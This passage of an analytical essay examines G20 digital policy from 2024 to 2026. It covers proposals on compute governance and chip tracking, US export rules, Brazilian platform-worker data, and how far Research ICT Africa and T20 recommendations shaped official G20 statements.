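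They argue for governing AI through compute because chips are physical objects that few companies can make, whereas anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models. Large clusters of chips use so much power that they are hard to hide, and regulators can measure how much computing they do. Punishing harm after it happens, as governments usually prefer, makes little sense for a catastrophe so large that nobody could pay for the damage. In such cases, a government can withhold compute in advance.

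Even so, Sastry and colleagues call remote enforcement "highly speculative" and say it may be justified only where the expected harm is extremely high. They acknowledge that hackers could seize the off switch, that governments could abuse it, and that restrictions push rivals to build their own supply chains. They therefore already accept much of the brief's case against such controls.

Newer proposals avoid relying on a switch held by one country. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure around the chip and a second processor that checks claims about how the chip is used without revealing the computation. Several governments could then agree on a rule and verify that the others follow it. Ordinary inspection would not be enough because, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out, an inspector could not tell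 permitted and forbidden computations apart by their physical traces. The technology is not ready yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a version that reports a chip's location would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Even then, anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the location.

### Whose consent is enough

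The brief makes an exception for on-chip controls that countries jointly decide to use for narrow, high-risk activities, such as lethal autonomous weapons. Vipra and colleagues say that remote verification might increase trust in such a case. They therefore disagree with supporters of compute controls mainly about whether a few states may impose controls on everyone else.

Requiring consent protects weak countries from strong ones, but it also lets a government that is building something dangerous refuse to sign. The United States and its allies can restrict a country's access to chips without its consent because so few companies make them, and the brief wants to break up that concentration. Sastry and colleagues note that spreading compute to many states could make it harder to coordinate on responsible use. They also note that if only states with strong institutions may have chips, the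 poorest countries will mostly go without. Nobody has a way to share compute widely and still easily cut off a dangerous user.

Autonomous weapons are an odd choice of exception, because a drone can recognise targets with a small model on a cheap chip, far below the scale at which anyone proposes to control hardware. Sastry and colleagues say that specialised military AI probably needs other kinds of regulation. An agreement on very large training runs would suit the technology better, since these runs need thousands of chips at one site or a few linked sites.

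The brief's answer on misuse is also thin. It says concentrated supply chains do not prevent harmful uses of AI and only make beneficial ones more expensive, but high prices affect harmful users too. The argument works for armies, which will pay almost anything, and much less well for criminals or small extremist groups. The brief also has no answer to a state that has many chips and refuses to join any agreement. The evidence suggests only that agreed verification might restrain the states that do join, if engineers can make it secure.

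### The American rules of 2026

The United States has meanwhile acted without a G20 agreement. One bill, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism to show whether smugglers have diverted them. *Tracking AI Chips*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes smuggling as large enough to undermine existing export controls.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. The bill would let the Commerce Department choose among several verification methods, including periodic inspections and signals that reveal a chip's location. The quoted text does not require remote shutdown, although location signals are a form of the monitoring that Vipra and colleagues oppose. An industry association to which Nvidia belongs called the tracking requirements "potentially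 infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports congressman Bill Foster's account that Nvidia's own staff told him tracking was feasible. In November, Congress was considering including the bill in its annual defence legislation.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 goes further by purely legal means. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or some other countries. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, says the rule is meant to stop anyone getting round existing restrictions by remotely using data centres in third countries.

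Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 15,840 units. The threshold is therefore around 760 H100s, far fewer than leading labs use to train their models.

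The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers and users with headquarters in the United States. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian university can. The US government justifies the rule by citing the risk that chips will end up in China. A regional facility of the kind the brief proposes would need US permission to buy these chips.

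The rule is good evidence for the brief's claim that a few countries' decisions may shape everyone's access to AI. But the brief's proposed ban on remote hardware controls would not have affected the rule, which doesn't put anything on the chip. To prevent it, the G20 would have had to limit export licensing, and the United States is very unlikely to have agreed to that.

### Cheaper models and larger ones

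The brief's case against large models has held up less well. In 2024, Vipra and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how much capability improves as models grow, and called this an ideal moment to reconsider spending so much on large ones. The best models of late 2026 are vastly more capable than those of 2024, and their makers have kept buying more compute. Size isn't necessarily the reason, because better algorithms and more time to reason before answering also helped. But extra reasoning time also takes compute, so a government that had waited because of the brief would probably be further behind.

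Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that better algorithms and chips reduce the compute and money needed for a given level of AI ability each year, while the most advanced models need more of both. Specialised models can need far less compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes better than people can, used about a hundredth of the compute that went into models like GPT-4.

How this affects the brief depends on what a country wants AI for. A health ministry that wants to translate leaflets or sort X-rays needs a fixed level of ability, which it will soon be able to buy cheaply. That weakens the case for building its own expensive computing cluster and supports the brief's suggestion to look at smaller models for specific uses. A country that wants to influence how AI develops has to keep up with the leaders, and the cost of doing so is still rising.

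Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, help the health ministry too. The best ones come from Chinese labs and are some months behind the leading American models. A university in Nairobi can adapt one without paying for the original training. But the new US rule may slow down the Chinese labs that pay for that training, because it limits the computing power they can rent abroad. Free models reduce the need to own computing power, but poorer countries still depend on whoever trains the next one.

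### When an app sets the pay

Most people are more likely to meet concentrated digital power at work than in a data centre. In 2024 Gillwald was the second of seven authors of another T20 Brasil brief, on digital work: Rocha de Siqueira, Gillwald and colleagues, in *Data Governance For Inclusive Development*, argue that digital jobs will widen existing inequalities unless workers get better protection. (The later book chapter by Rocha de Siqueira, Teixeira and colleagues, *Data governance for inclusive development and decent work*, does not have Gillwald as an author.)

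The brief begins with services delivered over the internet, such as programming or data labelling, because exports of these have grown faster than exports of goods and other services. Firms in rich countries increasingly outsource such work to poorer ones, where people often do it on a phone, without guaranteed minimum pay. But most of the brief's figures cover Brazilian drivers and couriers, whose work cannot be exported.

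Several of these figures are also wrong. Rocha de Siqueira and colleagues write that platform work is the primary source of income for 52.2% of Brazil's digital workers, and contrast this with richer countries, where they say it is usually a second income. The number comes from a survey by IBGE, Brazil's statistics office. IBGE's own account, *In 2022, 1.5 million persons worked through services applications in Brazil* (Belandi, 2023), shows that 52.2% is the share of platform workers whose main job was through ride-hailing or taxi apps. The survey asked only about main jobs, as IBGE states in its 2024 edition, so it can't show how many people use platforms for extra money. The brief's contrast with richer countries may be true, but this survey does not support it.

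The brief also says 91.7% of platform workers are in on-demand services. This appears to be the sum of the 52.2% in passenger transport and the 39.5% who use delivery apps, but IBGE warns that one person can be in both groups.

The figures on apps' control over workers are much more reliable. In 2022, 97.3% of drivers on private ride-hailing apps and 84.3% of delivery workers said the app set their pay for each task. More than 85% of each group said it also determined which customers they served. By 2024 the figure for drivers' pay was 91.2%, which is still very high for workers who are mostly self-employed in formal terms.

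Belandi also compares people who do similar work with and without an app:

| Main job, late 2022 | Monthly earnings | Weekly hours | Hourly earnings | Contribute to social security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App drivers | R$2,454 | 47.9 | R$11.80 | 23.6% |
| Other passenger drivers | R$2,412 | 40.9 | R$13.60 | 43.9% |
| App motorcycle couriers | R$1,784 | 47.6 | R$8.70 | 22.3% |
| Other motorcycle couriers | R$2,210 | 42.8 | R$11.90 | 39.8% |

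App drivers earn slightly more per month, but only because they work seven more hours a week. These figures support the brief's argument better than the ones it uses, although IBGE classes them as experimental.

### Protection, disclosure and the cost in jobs

Rocha de Siqueira and colleagues want governments to extend labour law and social insurance to platform workers "regardless of their classification". They also propose workers' representatives on company boards, support for community-owned platforms, and a right to bargain collectively. Because a platform can employ people in one country from an office in another, they want unions, companies and governments to negotiate across borders through the International Labour Organization.

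To bargain over pay, workers have to know how the app calculates it, so the brief would require platforms to disclose their "mathematical and algorithmic formulae" to workers' representatives. But if a driver's usual fare drops from R$20 to R$18, thousands of lines of code may not tell her whether the cause was lower demand, a larger cut for the company or a bad rating. A separate brief on algorithmic transparency for T20 Brasil instead recommends disclosing the criteria that platforms use to monitor and evaluate workers, which is more useful to a driver and exposes fewer trade secrets.

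Rocha de Siqueira and colleagues cite Spain's Riders' Law and a Brazilian bill of March 2024 as good practice. They date the Spanish law to August 2011, but it came into force in August 2021, and their own 2022 source calls it a new regulation. The two examples also conflict, because Spain presumes that delivery riders are employees, while the Brazilian bill would create a category of "autonomous platform worker" with minimum pay, limits on hours, social security contributions and maternity leave.

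This difference matters for the main objection to such laws, that they reduce jobs and workers' freedom to choose their hours. The brief hardly discusses this objection. An employer that must pay riders by the hour has good reason to fix their shifts and hire fewer of them at quiet times. Deliveroo left Spain in 2021, though it said the reason was the investment it would need to compete there.

Brazilian data suggest that restricting platform work could harm workers. Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Política Monetária* (2025) counts about 770,000 app drivers and couriers in 2015 and 2.1 million in 2025, and attributes the growth to new technology and the low cost of starting. Belandi reports that among people with the least schooling, platform workers earned over 30% more per month than others. People without qualifications may have no better offer, and a law that makes it harder to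 join an app would hurt them most.

An app that sets the fare and picks the passenger has taken away much of a driver's independence, leaving mainly the choice of when to work. The Brazilian bill is meant to keep that choice while adding insurance and a minimum rate. Raising app drivers' hourly earnings to the level of other drivers would take an increase of about 15%, which the company would have to absorb or pass on to passengers, some of whom would then take the bus. It is unknown how many jobs would be lost as a result, but governments could find out if platforms published annual figures on worker numbers and pay, as the brief proposes.

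## What reached the G20's official texts

Governments took up parts of this agenda in 2024 and 2025, nearly always in a weaker form. It is harder to tell how much of it came from Gillwald or the T20. The best evidence is explicit credit in an official text. Matching wording is weaker evidence, because the wording in both texts may come from a third. A shared theme is weaker still, since many governments and UN agencies already wanted cheaper internet access and fairer AI.

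An exact match between Gillwald's wording and a G20 text is not necessarily evidence of her influence. G20 leaders used the phrase "data for development" in Osaka in 2019, four years before her essay "Data for Development". The G20's digital ministers acknowledged "the role of data for development" in 2024, a year after the essay.

### What Brazil's ministers took up

T20 Brasil finished its recommendations by the middle of 2024, early enough for ministers to use them. Its *Communiqué* condenses more than 300 briefs into ten priorities. Two are digital: a new group on data governance, and more cooperation on connectivity, DPI and AI. The *Task Force 05 Statement*, from T20 Brasil's digital task force, is more specific and asks the G20 to invest in networks, subsidise broadband and devices for poor households, and pay for research on meaningful connectivity.

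In September 2024, the G20's digital ministers agreed a declaration in Maceió that defined meaningful connectivity much as the T20 did, by quality, safety and price as well as access (G20, 2024). The ministers offered no subsidies, but they welcomed guidelines for measuring connectivity and wanted such measures to reflect "the perspectives of the underserved and unconnected". Partridge and Castello had argued the same year that statistics must include people who are offline.

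This is only a shared theme, though, because the ministers credited the ITU with helping to develop the guidelines. A speaker at IGF's *Innovative regulatory strategies to digital inclusion* (2025) also said the ITU had developed the concept for Brazil's G20. The working group's report on measurement, G20 Brasil (2024), includes recommendations for increasing countries' statistical capacity, so officials had more than one source for the idea.

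The T20 got less on DPI and AI. It had asked for common DPI principles that included data justice, and for a permanent research fund. The ministers recalled the framework from India's presidency and welcomed digital identity principles that the OECD had helped to write, but they did not agree to data justice or the fund. For high-risk AI, the task force wanted compulsory impact assessments and external audits. The ministers preferred "innovation-friendly" policies and voluntary technology transfer. They took note of the T20 in a list of engagement groups but mentioned none of its ideas.

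The leaders' declaration from Rio in November also linked digital inclusion to universal and meaningful connectivity, and it had a section on AI. Data Privacy Brasil's *Agenda-setting and networked influence in digital policy* credits part of this to the São Luís Declaration, a joint statement on AI by the T20 and the G20's civil society, labour and women's groups. Data Privacy Brasil co-led the T20's digital task force, so it is describing its own influence. The paper reports "explicit references" to the statement's terms in the leaders' text but does not quote any. It also mentions that the AI section covers the dignity of workers. This is the closest the leaders came to the T20's brief on platform work, but workers' dignity was already a priority of the Brazilian government.

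There is better evidence from the following year, when South Africa proposed a G20 task force on AI and named the São Luís Declaration as a meaningful contribution to policy in this area. Four engagement groups deserve the credit for the declaration, and Data Privacy Brasil's account of the drafting does not mention Gillwald. The business group took part in the talks but refused to sign, partly because the other groups wanted strong language on regulation.

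### The Data20 and the compute agreement

The T20's most prominent digital proposal, a Data20 (D20), failed. Kapoor, Bioni and Diepeveen (2024) proposed it in *Call to Action* because each G20 group was discussing data separately. The women's group looked at the gender gap, for instance, while the Digital Economy Working Group looked at digital public infrastructure. The Data20 would have brought these groups together with government officials to share what they knew. A committee of experts would have served across at least three presidencies so that the work did not start again every year.

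According to Data Privacy Brasil, some officials liked the idea, but government representatives objected that the G20 lacked the institutional resources for it, such as a permanent secretariat. The proposal was meant to fix the G20's lack of continuity, but it failed because the G20 had no body that could provide that continuity. By 2025 the proposal was no longer on the T20's own list of digital recommendations. Data Privacy Brasil maintains that the campaign still taught people to see data governance as a question of power, which may be true but is very hard to test.

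The compute agreement that Vipra, Gillwald and their co-authors proposed did not reach the ministers. The T20 task force's statement kept a call to invest in "publicly accessible computational resources" but dropped the ban on remote hardware controls, the brief's most contested demand, so no government had to reject it. None of the communiqué's ten priorities mentions compute. The Maceió declaration refers once to "harnessing data and compute resources" in developing countries but makes no commitment to share any.

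### South Africa's agenda

Gillwald's ideas are much easier to recognise in the plan South Africa wrote for the working group at the start of its presidency. G20 South Africa's *Digital Economy Working Group* (2025) defines data justice as redressing both the possible harms of data-driven technologies and the "uneven distribution of opportunities". T20 South Africa's page for the task force that Gillwald co-chaired similarly refers to "the uneven distribution of harms and opportunities" associated with such technologies.

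The plan also includes her argument about people who stay offline. According to the plan, many poorer countries have over 90% broadband coverage but less than 20% of their people online, because of prices and a lack of skills and awareness. Afrobarometer's data suggest that these figures were out of date for much of Africa. Its planned activities included a workshop on modernising and funding statistics.

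The plan does not name its drafters. South Africa's communications department chaired the working group. According to the plan, the only partners were UN agencies and the OECD, and officials were still looking for local ones, so Research ICT Africa probably had no formal role yet. But Gillwald was advising the government, so she may well have supplied some of the text.

Data Privacy Brasil makes a competing claim that the handover from Brazil to South Africa brought in the language of data justice, a concept it traces to the scholar Linnet Taylor. Both accounts could be right. The emphasis on opportunities as well as harms is closer to Gillwald's writing, so I would count this as a case where the wording matches hers and could plausibly have reached the officials from her.

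The T20's 2025 recommendations came after the plan, so they can't have shaped it. Some of the influence ran from the working group to the T20. In T20 South Africa's *Communiqué* (2025), the digital task force cites the working group's findings on digital inclusion as evidence. The task force made five recommendations, which the table compares with the G20's *Digital Economy Working Group Chair's Statement* (2025), the outcome of the ministers' meeting in Cape Town.

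| T20 recommendation | Nearest official text, September 2025 | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Fund digital statistics | Support for evidence-based policy and disaggregated data, but no money | Shared theme |
| Develop integrated data governance that is equitable and just | Voluntary guidelines for "integrated governance" of DPI | Matching wording |
| Put people first in DPI, with offline, multilingual and assisted options | "Humans and their development at the center", with none of the three options | Shared theme |
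| Protect platform workers' labour and data rights | Nothing | None |
| Harmonise rules for digital currencies | Nothing | None |

The phrase about humans at the centre comes from the Maceió declaration, so it is not evidence of the 2025 task force's influence. The last two recommendations may have failed because T20 South Africa's *T20 High-Level Recommendations* (2025), which the T20 presented to the G20 in June, contains only the first three. Digital currencies are also mainly the responsibility of finance ministries and central banks.

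Members of the task force later wrote a paper on the debates and points of tension behind the communiqué. Research ICT Africa's summary quotes them as wanting African experience to inform both the control of systemic risk and a "development-oriented agenda". These aims can conflict, because strict rules for AI may slow the investment that poorer countries want. To reconcile them, the communiqué recommends that governments add attention to rights and wider support for human development to their risk-based rules, but the ministers kept to the risk-based approach.

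### The document that names Research ICT Africa

The strongest trace of Gillwald's work is in the output of the separate AI task force, which met in Cape Town a day after the digital ministers. G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025) reports that the meeting "noted" an annex called "Data Governance Priorities for Equitable and Sustainable AI", produced by the African Union, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and Research ICT Africa. The statement doesn't credit Gillwald personally. Research ICT Africa's *RIA responds to G20 issue statements* (2025) says that she led the institute's support for the presidency that year.

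The document was meant to help countries work out their approach to trustworthy data and AI. The chair's statement presents it together with the conclusions of a G20 workshop on the same subject:

- Data governance should widen access to good data for AI, and should also secure consent and compensation for rights holders.
- Technology companies should contribute to national AI projects in places where they "extract data value".
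- Public and private money should support shared pools of data, with priority for local languages.
- Governments should encourage data sharing that gives researchers and small firms a fair chance against larger ones.

The point about companies is the closest either September statement comes to Gillwald's demand for a share of the gains from data, but it only encourages companies to contribute and sets no amount. The same summary also refers to the importance of data free flow with trust, the principle whose name Gillwald had objected to in June. The digital ministers' meeting supported that principle twice, with the stronger words "reaffirmed" and "reiterated". The G20 thus accepted that data governance should be fairer but kept its existing position on data flows.

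Research ICT Africa also says it helped prepare four of the seven documents attached to the digital ministers' statement. Its *Universal and Equitable Digital Inclusion Framework* describes one of these, a framework it developed with the ITU and the Development Bank of Southern Africa. The framework examines coverage, then demand, then conditions such as governance and finance, and draws on the institute's After Access surveys. It is probably the attached document most influenced by Gillwald's earlier work.

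Two others concern DPI. Research ICT Africa's *DPI Public Value Measurement Framework* describes a way to measure DPI's benefits, and the institute's *Guidelines for integrated governance of DPI* gives advice on governing it. The institute prepared both with six other organisations, including the ITU and the UN Development Programme. The fourth, *Guidelines for access to data for researchers*, covers how researchers, start-ups and small firms can get data from governments and companies. Research ICT Africa says it came from work with two groups at the University of Pretoria.

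In their statement, the ministers thank Research ICT Africa as a knowledge partner but do not name it as a producer of any of these four. The institute's account is credible because it names co-authors who could easily contradict it. However, the institute exaggerates elsewhere by calling itself the only knowledge partner from Africa, when the official list also includes the University of Pretoria, the African Development Bank and the African Telecommunications Union.

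Having a document attached is also a modest success, since the meeting "noted" the guidelines on governing digital public infrastructure and described them as "flexible, non-prescriptive and voluntary". Gillwald and her Brazilian co-authors asked for compulsory data-sharing policies in 2024, but the 2025 statement says only that companies "are encouraged" to make datasets available.

### Others who wanted the same words

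The AI task force's statement calls data governance "a foundation for equitable AI". The phrase sounds like Research ICT Africa's work, but the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, used almost the same one on the same day (South Centre, *G20 Task Force*, 2025). In its full speech to the meeting (South Centre, 2025), the South Centre attributed the task force's agenda to priorities that developing countries in the G20 had championed. It also said the agenda echoed a statement on AI by the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa.

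UN agencies were also writing parts of the text. UNESCO prepared a toolkit on AI and inequality, and South Africa's communications minister, Malatsi, credited it for this in *Opening address G20 Digital Economy Working Group*. The Global Digital Compact had put data governance on the UN's agenda before South Africa took over the G20 presidency. The African Union is a source less independent of Gillwald, because she worked on its data policy.

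Britain's foreign ministry and Canada's International Development Research Centre paid for Research ICT Africa's work on the presidency. This meant that two G20 members were funding an adviser to a third, although there is no sign that they dictated its advice.

Without Gillwald, the September statements would almost certainly still have mentioned data governance, but they would have been less likely to include a framework that treats demand as a separate problem from coverage. Research ICT Africa's *Policy, regulatory and industry responses to demand-side constraints on digital inclusion*, a paper for the working group, calls for "transversal" policy, meaning policy that deals with income and schooling as well as telecoms. The T20 communiqué uses the same unusual word for the same idea. The ministers' statement has neither the word nor a plan of that kind, which suggests the limits of her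 influence.

### Why there was no ministerial declaration

Both Cape Town meetings ended in chair's statements, which South Africa issued in its own name. Research ICT Africa says that officials first prepared the digital meeting's statement as a ministerial declaration, and the text supports this. Most paragraphs begin with "The meeting", but several still use "we", as a joint declaration would. The list of annexes also contains a leftover European Union comment that the numbering doesn't match.

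Research ICT Africa blames unnamed "key G20 Member States" for refusing to support the agenda, and calls the result a "collapsed compromise". The United States is the most likely objector. The week before, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, had told the UN Security Council that his country rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. Other members may have had objections too.

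South Africa could have restored the language of its original plan, because a chair's statement doesn't require anyone else's consent. It mostly kept the softer wording. The plan's priority of "equitable, inclusive, and just" AI had become "equitable, inclusive, trustworthy and sustainable", and data justice had been dropped. South Africa may have hoped to save the text for the leaders' summit, or may have had no time to rewrite it. In either case, the statement kept the weak wording of a compromise although the members had reached no agreement.

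Research ICT Africa seems to have had mixed views of the outcome. In *A networked approach to capacity building* (2025), it called the digital agenda "vague and non-committal". Five days later, in *Building camels, not horses* (2025), it said that it had "helped shape conversations" on inclusion, DPI and AI. The earlier criticism fits the official text better.

### The Johannesburg declaration

The leaders agreed on a declaration in Johannesburg that November without the United States, which boycotted the summit. TechCabal's *Africa at the centre* reports that the declaration supports "sovereign AI capabilities" for Africa, long-term partnerships, and investment that creates lasting value on the continent. All three points closely follow the AI task force's September statement. The passage concerns the AI for Africa Initiative, which the African Union developed with the South African presidency,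 so it provides good evidence of the African Union's influence but little about the T20's.

The leaders also noted a UNESCO facility that advises governments on AI policy. According to ICTD, a research centre on tax and development, they also committed to inclusive data governance. Inclusive data governance is a theme of Gillwald's work too, but there is no sign that the leaders adopted her more specific demands.

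Outside assessments of the presidency as a whole were lukewarm. Global Policy Forum's *Solidarity, equality and sustainability?* calls the outcome "a mixed bag at best". The *Leaders' Declaration Analysis Report* (2026) from IEJ, a South African economic think tank, compares the declaration with the presidency's original ambitions and points to constraints from geopolitics and from within South Africa's government.

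The American absence made no legal difference, because G20 declarations aren't binding. Its practical effect depends on the subject. African governments and other donors can pay for better statistics without Washington, but they can do much less about access to chips or the conduct of large platforms, because the United States controls chip exports and is home to most of those platforms.

### The agenda in 2026

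The United States took over the presidency in December 2025 and said that it would not invite South Africa. Its announced priorities were cutting regulation, securing affordable energy and promoting new technologies. In *The relevance of the G20 for a southern digital governance agenda*, Gurumurthy and Chami saw early signs of a programme driven by private-sector interests, with fewer protective rules. Gurumurthy is not a neutral observer, since she co-led the 2025 task force, but the announced priorities leave little room for its recommendations.

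It is unclear what became of the digital working group, the AI task force and the T20 under the American presidency. The G20 has no secretariat to keep them going. Data Privacy Brasil points out that it also has no permanent website, and that the engagement groups depend on each host's priorities and resources. A host government that loses interest in a subject can end years of work on it by not calling a meeting.

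Some of the people involved have shifted their efforts to the UN. Research ICT Africa argued in October 2025 that work on fair data and AI governance had to continue outside the G20, through the Global Digital Compact and the African Union's policies. Data Privacy Brasil is an observer in the UN's working group on data governance, and it planned to take priorities shared by groups in the Global South to the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and could reopen the digital discussions. It would not have to start from South Africa's texts, because the other members never jointly adopted the September statements or their annexes.
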